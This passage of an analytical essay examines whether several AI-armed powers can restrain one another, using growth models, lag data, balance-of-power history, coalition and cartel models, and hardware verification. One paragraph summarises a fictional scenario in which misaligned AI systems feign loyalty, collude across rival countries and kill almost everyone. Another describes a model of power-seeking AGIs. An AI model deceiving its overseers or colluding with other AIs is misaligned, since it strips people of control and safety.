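Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. A country behind the frontier can copy technology that the leader has to discover. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI announced o1, an earlier model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph of performance against computing power, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another one on its answers, and buyers of chips, phones and robots can take them apart to see how they work.

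He expects a lot of diffusion by default, for commercial reasons. AGI would supply abundant mental labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by combining their AI with those resources, for instance by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots. If several American companies competed for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. Washington could forbid the sales, but America would be poorer and its AI companies would lose customers, some of whom would turn to Chinese AI.

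The fourth objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, only two people would be left after seven rounds, and 49 of the original 51 winners would have lost. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

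Davidson has four replies. People sometimes gamble anyway, as coup plotters do. A bloc of democracies might trust its shared ideology to hold it together. AI might allow binding promises never to split again. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most persuasive. But a government strong enough to hold the country together might itself be the small group that cuts everyone else out.

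He concludes that the leading country could plausibly reach more than half of world output and then outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would do this. Americans might object to excluding other democracies and making themselves poorer. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make such an effort, because obedient AI would let the group run the government and much of the economy and block any sale it disliked.

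That condition is a serious problem for the claim that internal monopolies are tolerable as long as there are several of them. American technology is hard to contain in large part because American companies compete with each other. A single owner of all American AI would have no domestic rival to undercut it and could refuse to sell. The more complete the monopoly inside the leading pole, the better that pole's chance of leaving the others behind and ending multipolarity.

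Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, since a company is easier to coordinate than a country. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later decided that he had counted the nine months from too early a point, because the company's AI might first improve itself a great deal through better software. He now thinks success is more plausible, but still unlikely.

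Economic dominance also might not give a country complete control over its rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still can't dictate to Russia, a nuclear power. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whose views Rodriguez summarises, add that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be certain it would work. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence, but replied that a country so far ahead in technology might eventually find a way to disable its rivals' weapons.

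### Space resources

Growth on Earth eventually reaches the limits of technology. The leader would then stop growing and the others would catch up, so a lead gained through faster growth would be temporary. In his second argument, Davidson describes how such a lead could become permanent.

Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that controlled the rest would have well over 99.9% of the solar system's resources, and countries confined to Earth couldn't make up for that by copying its technology. Suppose a country with 90% of world output takes 90% of the resources in space. Its share would stay the same, but its lead would be locked in, because the others would have too few resources left to catch up even after matching its technology.

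It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could take 90% or more of the solar system. It might if the first to arrive could claim everything, but other countries would have a strong reason to resist unless the leader convinced them that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves the question open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what governments would need to do if technology advanced very fast, lists races for resources beyond the Earth among the main challenges and recommends starting work now on the legal framework for claims to those resources.

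### Secrecy when AI does the research

Davidson's conclusion depends on how hard it is to keep technology secret, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, thinks keeping it secret will get much easier. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) had already argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress were gradual. It claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, a lead of between four months and three years might be worth as much as those 30 years. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project.

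Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time in this argument. When every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's extra ideas help it find new ones faster, so its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same, as in Davidson's equation. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks sharply as progress speeds up. To keep a three-year lead when everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs as many secret ideas as it would for a 30-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that if progress is spread among many projects, a strong automatic force works against any of them pulling far enough ahead. He still thought that a single corporation with 30% of the important research could probably do so.

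Kokotajlo replied to Davidson's note with a newer version of the argument about secrecy. Technology leaks because people talk, change jobs and spy. Once AI systems do the research, no person needs to know the sensitive details, and a human spy can't join a team made up entirely of software. Reverse engineering wouldn't help much either. If the leader's economy were running at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to understand a new product, and it would be obsolete by the time they had copied it.

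Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he believes they account for only a small part of diffusion compared with selling products and publishing results. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies starts with clues. Their disagreement came from different assumptions about who would have strong AI. Davidson assumed that the followers would have it too, either their own or rented from the leader, in which case copying would speed up along with everything else. Kokotajlo assumed that only one side would have superintelligence for several crucial months, which would let the leader outrun anyone who tried to copy it.

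They also disagree about the period that follows. Davidson expects rapid software progress to stall before robots and factories have multiplied very far, which would give the followers years to match the leader's AI. Kokotajlo expects the software progress and the physical growth to overlap, so that a leader six months ahead would already control more than half of the useful physical economy when the others caught up.

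Rivals might catch up with a leading AI power without stealing its secrets. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) accepts that AI systems could keep secrets better than employees do, but notes that competitors may reach the same breakthrough independently because they start from the same published science. Rivals also need only enough strength to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to rule everyone.

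### How long an attack takes

A leader that feared its rivals would catch up might use its head start to disable them instead of waiting to outgrow them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a single AI system is to end up in control. The actors in their model are artificial general intelligences that seek power for themselves. The first to become capable can attack, and the second tries to have a defence ready in time. A successful attack permanently disempowers the defender.

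In the simplest version, one system ends up in control if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Lag time is how far the second system trails the first. The time each system takes to become capable appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so slow development alone doesn't protect anyone. The attacker has the advantage because, even if defence is as quick to prepare as attack, the defender starts later and loses.

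In the paper's illustrative examples, a single winner is almost certain if the lag averages 60 units of time, attack takes about six and defence about three. The chance falls to about 0.3% if the lag is 15, attack takes about 30 and defence still takes three. The paper's provisional conclusion is that attack will be faster than defence, partly because of how software security works. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. The defender has the advantage only with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws.

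More elaborate versions of the model give results more favourable to multipolarity. An attacker facing many rivals has to divide its resources and defeat all of them. If no system knows whether it is in the lead, attacking is riskier and defence more attractive, since a stronger system may be about to strike. Having more developers also tends to shorten the lag between the first and the second, because some of them fill the gap. This is another reason to worry about governments merging their national labs. Two merged projects would have fewer competitors between them, and each might know fairly well which was ahead.

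Governments have more to fear from a failed attack than the actors in the simple model do, and few would attack just because they could. The inequality is still useful because it shows which quantities matter. Nobody knows how long a disabling attack or a defence against it would take, but researchers measure how far the followers lag behind the leader.

### How quickly others catch up today

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It later found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026.

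Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data, so the open-weight lag also roughly indicates how far behind China is. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 the week Kimi K2.6 came out. The five-month gap is close to the six months estimated by 80,000 Hours.

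The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's running research collection, *Open-weight models*, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and at about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture. Cyber capabilities are especially relevant because a leader could use software attacks to hold back its rivals.

All these figures are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes an open model's score on the day of its release and finds the earliest closed model that had already reached it. By this measure, on 17 June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Both scored 51 on the index used, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to match it. The measured lag reflects a sudden jump at the frontier only after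 an open model has caught up. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes followers look closer than they are.

Practical use suggests that the followers' gains are real. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. By contrast, they say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it caused a sensation in January 2025.

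There is also some evidence that AI makes copying faster, as Davidson expected. When Firefox developers publish a security fix before users receive the update, the fix is a clue to the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model months behind the frontier, could work backwards from such fixes to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Software is an easy case, however, because the published code contains the solution, while a chip or robot reveals much less about how to manufacture it.

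### How often the lead changes hands

A runaway leader would hold the top position and widen its lead. No company had done this by spring 2026. The table shows each time a different company took the highest score among the models in Epoch AI's data, starting with OpenAI's o3.

| Release | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
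| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

The lead passed from one company to another six times in less than a year. Several of the margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the companies were very close and their exact order is doubtful. By June Anthropic led on the separate index that gave Claude Fable 5 its score of 60.

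Every company in the table is American. China stayed a few months behind the United States, close enough to remain a pole, but never took the lead. So although the evidence is against a runaway leader among companies, the United States has led steadily among countries, and its advantage could start to compound if research sped up.

### What export controls have done

Export controls are the closest thing today to the effort Davidson's leader would have to make. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

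The controls have probably helped to widen America's lead in hardware, but the United States was also spending far more than China, so the controls can't explain the whole increase. They also haven't stopped Chinese developers from smuggling chips or renting them abroad, even though chips are physical objects made in a few factories and should be far easier to contain than ideas.

The lag of open-weight models grew only from three months to four while the hardware gap grew considerably. This is most likely because the controls restrict chips, while methods still spread through publications, products and people who change jobs. The effect on models may also just be delayed, since developers kept using chips they had already bought or could rent. The restrictions on overseas data centres from November 2026 will be a better test.

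This record supports Davidson's view that blocking diffusion would take far more than current policy. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to restrict access to the models themselves, stop its companies from publishing and forbid many profitable sales abroad. It would also need its allies to do the same.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

Davidson and Kokotajlo both assume that AI will make research much faster, which is plausible given how quickly the inputs are growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective each year, and that improvements after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. Total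 human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, its much faster growth would drive the growth of total research effort, and the paper argues that a century of technological progress could then fit into a decade. Fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

These are inputs, and test results so far show a more modest change. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, and by about 12 in the year after that, which is nowhere near a tenfold speedup. We also can't tell from the scores how much was due to AI helping its developers and how much to more chips and staff, and a point on the index may take more research to gain at 155 than at 130.

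The value of a short lead depends heavily on how much research speeds up. Suppose the leader stays four months ahead. At ten times today's pace, which would fit a century of progress into ten years, those four months would contain as much progress as three years and four months do now. The United States had a slightly longer lead with the atomic bomb, four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and it did not come to rule the world. At a hundred times today's pace, four months would equal about 33 years, slightly more than the lead that Kokotajlo thinks would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era.

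## Whether rival poles restrain one another or join forces

Davidson left out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead, which is the response balancing theory addresses. If weaker poles reliably join forces against the strongest, several monopolies can restrain one another even while one of them leads. But the weaker poles might also stand by while the leader defeats its rivals one at a time, or strike too early and start a disastrous war. They might even agree with the leader to stop competing.

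### When the weaker poles can stop the strongest

Suppose that three poles hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the resources that decide a conflict, and that the side with more resources always wins. Any two of them can stop the third, since even the two weakest have 55% between them. But if the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, the two weaker poles have only 45% together, so the strongest would win even against a perfect alliance. Having three poles therefore doesn't guarantee that the other two can stop the strongest.

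Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, developed a mathematical theory of when such checks hold. They call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty, and say it has resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. They conclude that both kinds of stability are possible, though not necessarily likely, among any number of countries.

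A system can preserve every pole's sovereignty without preserving its share of resources. In the 45-35-20 world, the two stronger poles could agree to attack the weakest and divide its resources. If poles can give resources away, the weakest can save itself by handing five points to the strongest, which makes the shares 50, 35 and 15. The strongest still can't defeat the other two together. The middle pole will no longer help it attack, because any further gain would give the strongest more than half of all resources and leave nobody able to stop it. So the weakest pole keeps its sovereignty, but it has given up a quarter of its resources and brought the strongest close to dominance.

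These calculations depend heavily on which resources they include. All other countries together could easily exceed the United States in economic output, but no alliance could do so in compute. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) notes that some scholars call the world unipolar when one state holds half of its power resources, meaning a mix of military, economic, industrial and demographic strength. If compute were the only resource counted, the world would already be unipolar by this rule.

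The Stimson Center prefers to combine many measures of strength, partly because countries can convert one kind into another. In 1939 the United States had only the 19th-largest military in the world, and five years later it had the most powerful, because it had converted its factories to make weapons. Nobody can convert a car factory into a leading chip factory that quickly. A pole short of compute would probably have to restrain the leader with what it already had, such as nuclear weapons, raw materials or control of part of the chip supply chain.

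### How often balancing worked in the past

Many scholars of international relations have treated balancing as close to a universal law. Most of their evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines whether the law held in other times and places. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects the case studies, which cover seven systems of states.

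The researchers tested whether a rising power provokes balancing and whether systems therefore usually stay balanced. They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to stop the state that might dominate the whole system. A kingdom that sided with Assyria against a threatening neighbour did not count, because it was helping Assyria to rise. They also counted a state's efforts to strengthen itself against the rising power, such as copying its methods.

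| System | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | Dominated the region, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
| Greece, fifth century BCE | Persia | An alliance of Greek cities drove back its invasion |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BCE | Rome | Conquered every rival around the sea |
| India, about 600–232 BCE | Magadha | Became the core of an empire over most of the subcontinent |
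| China, up to 221 BCE | Qin | Conquered all the other kingdoms |
| Mesoamerica before the Spanish conquest | Aztecs | Dominated central Mexico, though some neighbours held out |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 CE | China | Korea, Vietnam and others accepted its seniority for long periods |

One power came to dominate all or most of the system in six of the seven cases, though this count is rough because domination came in degrees. Qin abolished its rivals, whereas Korea kept its own government but accepted China's seniority. Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means effective control of other states' foreign policy. Balancing clearly succeeded only when the Greeks resisted the Persians, and the sea also helped by slowing the Persians down.

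Kaufman and colleagues draw on several theories to explain why balancing so often fails. Every threatened state benefits if another stops the rising power, so states far from the danger tend to leave the effort to those on the front line. A front-line state that expects no help may submit early in the hope of better terms. The rising power can encourage this by offering some of its opponents a share of the gains, and it can bribe officials inside the states that still resist. Governments may also disagree about whom to fear. When several powers are ambitious, a coalition against the current leader can make it easier for another to take its place.

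Self-strengthening fails for different reasons. A reform that would help a state compete usually hurts someone powerful inside it, who then resists. Meanwhile, a conqueror with good administrators can use the soldiers and taxes gained from each conquest in the next, so a state that responds late faces a much stronger opponent.

A leading AI pole would have several of these advantages. It could offer cheap access to its models to any country that stayed out of an opposing alliance, and most countries already rent their AI from abroad. If AI research sped up, rivals would have only months to form an alliance. The balance in Europe also survived partly because new powers kept joining from the edge of the system, above all Russia and the United States. AI competition already covers the whole world, so no large power remains outside it to join.

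Still, the six-to-one count can't be applied directly to AI. In farming societies, anyone who conquered land gained wealth and soldiers, but a conqueror who seized a data centre might find that the owner had wiped the models and that the spare parts came from a hostile country. None of the states in these cases had nuclear weapons either. Political scientists also dispute the test itself, and the journal that published it carried a critical comment two years later, *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2009). One possible objection is that the sample may exaggerate how often empires win, because systems conquered by a famous empire attract more historians than other systems do.

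Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the subject, concludes in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicts strong versions of balancing theory. There is a case for a weak version, in which rivalry still pushes states to build up arms and form alliances, but these efforts don't reliably produce a balance. For people who live under one of several AI monopolies, the weak version means that the other monopolies will probably react if one pulls ahead, but may not react in time.

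Systems with exactly three poles seem to balance more reliably. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a 2024 article, examines three ancient cases, one from the eastern Mediterranean and two from China, and finds that the two weaker poles usually ally against the strongest. But it also finds that three-pole systems are more warlike than those with two poles or with many, and that when one pole suddenly declines, the others race to prey on it. The Stimson Center is less worried about multipolarity in general. It accepts that wars are more frequent in multipolar periods, but says they are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers.

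### Which coalitions hold together

An alliance against the leader can fall apart after it wins, and its members know this beforehand. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, model this problem for societies where nobody can make binding political promises. A ruling coalition has to be strong enough to defeat any challenger and stable enough that no group inside it can break away and take over. The model is about rulers inside a country, but AI poles are in a similar position because no authority above them can enforce their agreements.

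In a simple example, three poles have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half of the total power can remove the rest. No pole has a majority alone, but any two do. Once two poles have removed the third, however, the stronger of them has more than half of the remaining power and can remove the other.

| Pair that takes over | Pole it removes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | The 4 removes the 3 |
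| 3 and 5 | 4 | The 5 removes the 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | The 5 removes the 4 |

If any two of the three poles joined forces to eliminate the third, the stronger partner would hold more than half of the remaining power and could then remove the weaker one. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three poles survive, even without promises or goodwill between them.

If a fourth pole with a power of 10 is added, the total is 22 and a majority needs more than 11. The three original poles have 12 together, so they can remove the newcomer. Balancing is most effective in this case because the three know they will be safe from one another afterwards, and the newcomer can't bribe any of them to change sides. It is stronger than any two of them together, so it could later remove its partners.

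The margin is narrow, though. If the newcomer's power grows from 10 to 12, the two sides tie and neither can remove the other. At 13 it has a majority and can remove everyone else. The three smaller poles have to act while it is still at 10 or 11, and if it is growing quickly, they may have little time.

By the same reasoning, adding poles of nearly equal strength doesn't steadily add safety. Two are unstable, because the slightly stronger one removes the other. Three are stable, for example with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. With four, any three can remove the fourth and form a stable group. Five and six also shrink to three. Seven are stable, because three are no longer a majority, and the members of any group of four, five or six couldn't trust one another afterwards. The next stable number is 15. Two is the worst number above one, and the world has two poles by the strict definition.

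These results depend on demanding assumptions. Everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and strength doesn't change during the contest. The stronger side always wins and suffers no losses. The losers never return. Every member also prefers to share power with as few others as possible, so loyalty and shared ideology make no difference.

Deterrence changes the assumption that a pole can win without losses. Suppose a pole with a power of 5 could gain 4 by removing its only rival, but would lose 100 if the rival managed to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attack is worth making only if the chance of retaliation is below 4%. An attacker that could not rehearse its strike could hardly be that confident of avoiding retaliation. Two unequal nuclear powers can therefore coexist for a long time, as the Cold War showed.

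But deterrence can also make a third party less safe. In the earlier example of poles with strengths 3, 4 and 5, suppose only the two strongest have nuclear weapons. The pole of strength 4 previously refused to ally with the strongest because it feared being attacked next. Now it has its own deterrent, so the two can safely divide the weakest between them. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar between 1772 and 1795, when they divided Poland until none of it was left. They were rivals and kept one another in check, but this didn't protect Poland, because each took a share large enough to keep its place relative to the others.

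### Threats of sabotage and embargo

Nuclear weapons deter a physical attack more easily than they deter a race to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose deterring the race itself through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seems close to dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that fails, move to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

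The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while its progress and intentions are still uncertain. A government may therefore attack a harmless project, or wait until sabotage can no longer achieve anything. The decision is especially hard if the final advance comes from better software, because spies and satellites would see no new construction. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might mistake such a failure for an attack.

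Such threats could be more effective against a country with an internal monopoly, because one national project in a few large data centres is easier to watch and disable than half a dozen companies, any of which might make the crucial advance. This supports the claim that several monopolies can restrain one another. But the same concentration also makes the project easier for one person or faction to seize.

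Countries could also threaten to withhold parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought suggests that they might use this threat, or a threat of war, to obtain a copy of the leader's trained model. A copy would restore the balance much faster than an independent project could. America's foreign chip suppliers could already threaten to withhold supplies.

An embargo works better the longer the leader needs supplies. It could discourage a country that planned to spend ten years building factories and robots, but it would be much less useful against a project that expected to reach superintelligence within months on chips it already owned. The threat might also not be believable, because the leader is an ally that protects most of the suppliers.

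Forethought points out that a project run by several governments would be harder to restrain in this way. It would have more military power than any one member, fewer opponents, and perhaps the whole semiconductor supply chain inside it. If the Dutch and South Koreans joined MacAskill's coalition of democracies, outsiders would lose their best chance of imposing an embargo. The coalition would need internal checks to make up for the weaker outside restraint.

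### When fear leads to a first strike

Any threat of sabotage comes close to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) worry that America's adversaries might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring a decisive strategic advantage, even at some risk of nuclear war. They stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but the belief that it is possible would be enough to start a war.

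They list three things an adversary might doubt: whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. An invented example shows how these doubts could decide whether a government attacks. If it puts each possibility at 50%, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. If it also considers a preventive war one-tenth as bad as losing its sovereignty, and expects the war to remove the danger entirely, it will attack at any chance above 10%, including this one. If the United States could lower the government's estimate of the third possibility from 50% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and the government would wait.

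A promise of restraint would therefore be useful even if nobody fully believed it, but making it believable is difficult. Patell and Guest describe one problem as a shift in power. A promise that would hurt a country to break today may be worth breaking after the technology arrives, because the gains from domination would far outweigh any damage to the country's reputation. Intentions can also shift. Elections replace leaders, and great power may change the ones who stay, so an honest promise from this year's government doesn't guarantee how the country will act later.

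Their proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and changing who can authorise the use of AI in war. They also discuss technical measures that would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that had changed its mind. Most of the stronger measures need technology that doesn't exist yet. The United States accepted limits of this kind at some points in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

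Internal monopolies would make these promises harder to believe. A leader can make a promise more credible by giving it in public, so that voters and other governments can punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from breaking it. A ruler who controlled all the AI in a country and no longer needed its people wouldn't have to answer to voters at all. Laws and official procedures would also do little to reassure outsiders if one person could change them overnight.

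Learning that private companies were building the AI would not necessarily reassure a rival government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. Experts differ widely on how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range and a group led by Burdette at the low end.

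### When rivals stop competing

Besides competing too fiercely or too late, poles could join forces if they decide that they have more to fear from their own people or from newcomers than from one another. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent an army to help Austria crush the Hungarian revolution, although Russia and Austria were rivals in the Balkans. Monopolists with AI could similarly agree to return people who had fled, to block one another's models inside their borders, or to keep chips from anyone who might become a new pole. Orwell's three super-states in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are an extreme fictional example.

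Economists study the same problem among companies that fix prices. Suppose n equal rivals can share a benefit worth 1 in each period, so that each receives 1/n. Any member can cheat and take the whole benefit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody receives anything more. Let δ stand for patience, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. A member that keeps the agreement receives

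1/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))

and a member that cheats receives 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Collusion gets harder as the number of rivals grows because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. Two rivals need a patience of 0.5 to sustain collusion, while five need 0.8.

A ruler's patience depends partly on the chance of still being in power to enjoy later benefits. A ruler with a 30% chance of losing office each year can't value next year's benefit at more than 70% of this year's. Elections and coups therefore make a cartel harder to sustain, while an internal monopoly that protects its ruler from both makes a cartel easier to sustain.

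In the simple version, a cheat wins only once. A pole that broke an agreement on AI might instead win permanent control over everyone else. If this happens with probability q, and the cheat otherwise loses everything after one period, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − q)

When q, a pole's chance of taking everything, reaches 1/n, no amount of patience is enough to restrain it. A pole with a fifth of the benefits, for example, has no selfish reason to settle for that share if it has a better than one-in-five chance of taking everything.

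| Equal poles | Patience needed when nobody can win permanently | Chance of permanent victory that breaks any agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10% |

By lowering the chance that one pole could conquer the rest, deterrence also makes a cartel easier to keep together. The claim that several poles prevent a global monopoly on control is strongest in a world of a few secure blocs that can't defeat one another, but that is also where their rulers could most easily agree to leave one another alone.

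The formula does not make a cartel inevitable. Rulers often distrust each other too much to agree, even when they would all benefit, and poles of different sizes argue over shares. Russia and Austria cooperated in 1849, but within five years Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies in the Crimean War. In an ordinary market, however, customers are protected because a cartel needs many parties to agree, and that protection is weak when there are only two or three poles.

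The parties to a cartel might also be AI systems instead of governments. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems are both misaligned but appear loyal. They negotiate a peace treaty under which the two countries adopt a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The governments think it will enforce a fair settlement between them, but it serves the aims of the two systems that designed it and later kills almost everyone. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it describes how two poles could become one without either government noticing.

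### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Rivals also have good reasons to cooperate. A rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without the rivals' consent could prevent a reckless race, but it would also keep newcomers out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has similarly helped to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, while recognising five states that may keep theirs for now. Those five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and other countries have complained ever since that little has come of it.

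An agreement's terms are therefore a better guide to whether it is a cartel than its stated purpose. A safety agreement should limit what its members themselves may build or do, and cover dangers that outsiders also want to avoid. It is more suspicious if most of the burden falls on countries that had no part in writing it, or if it restricts emigration, access to foreign information or the choice of AI supplier. Publishing the agreement and letting new members join on known conditions both make it less suspicious. An end date forces members to defend the agreement again, although a cartel could simply renew it.

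The first official talks to judge in this way are between the United States and China. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its statement, the Chinese government calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

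A channel for incidents looks much more like a safety measure than a cartel. It could stop a government from mistaking an accident or a runaway AI system for an attack, and it takes nothing away from other countries. Both governments could use the dialogue to accept limits on their own most dangerous projects, or to decide which other countries may have advanced chips without those countries taking part. The announced terms give too little detail to tell which is more likely.

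Binding limits would need verification. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building it into the hardware by sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. The second processor could check what the chip is doing and issue a signed statement, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the chip.

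The second processor could also enforce rules set by its owner or by a quorum of states. One version requires several states to approve any large new training run. Another lets a leading country share a model with a rival on sealed chips. The rival could use the model privately but not copy or alter it, and the leader couldn't withdraw it. The rival would then be under less pressure to attack before it fell too far behind. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but early versions may be less secure, and a useful one would have to withstand tampering by governments.

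Such hardware would help a cartel as much as a safety agreement, because both need to catch cheats quickly. If cheating goes unnoticed for three periods instead of one, two equal rivals need a patience of about 0.79, rather than 0.5, to keep an agreement. Good verification lowers this threshold whatever the agreement is for. However, Petrie and colleagues want the design to be entirely open source so that outsiders could inspect how it works, which a secret cartel would dislike.

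The number of approvals required also matters. If five states must all agree to a large training run, any one of them can block it, which is strong protection against a joint project to dominate the rest. But one government could also block a change that all the others considered urgent. If four approvals are enough, the group can act more easily, but four states can outvote the fifth.

Being outvoted could have severe consequences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they receive regular software updates, perhaps every three months. If the quorum controlled those updates, four states could shut down the fifth's AI within about three months by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues also consider rules that would permanently guarantee some uses of a chip. A state about to join would have good reason to insist on such a guarantee, and to ask whether it covered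 enough computing power for the state to remain a pole.

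## What choice several poles leave to people and smaller states

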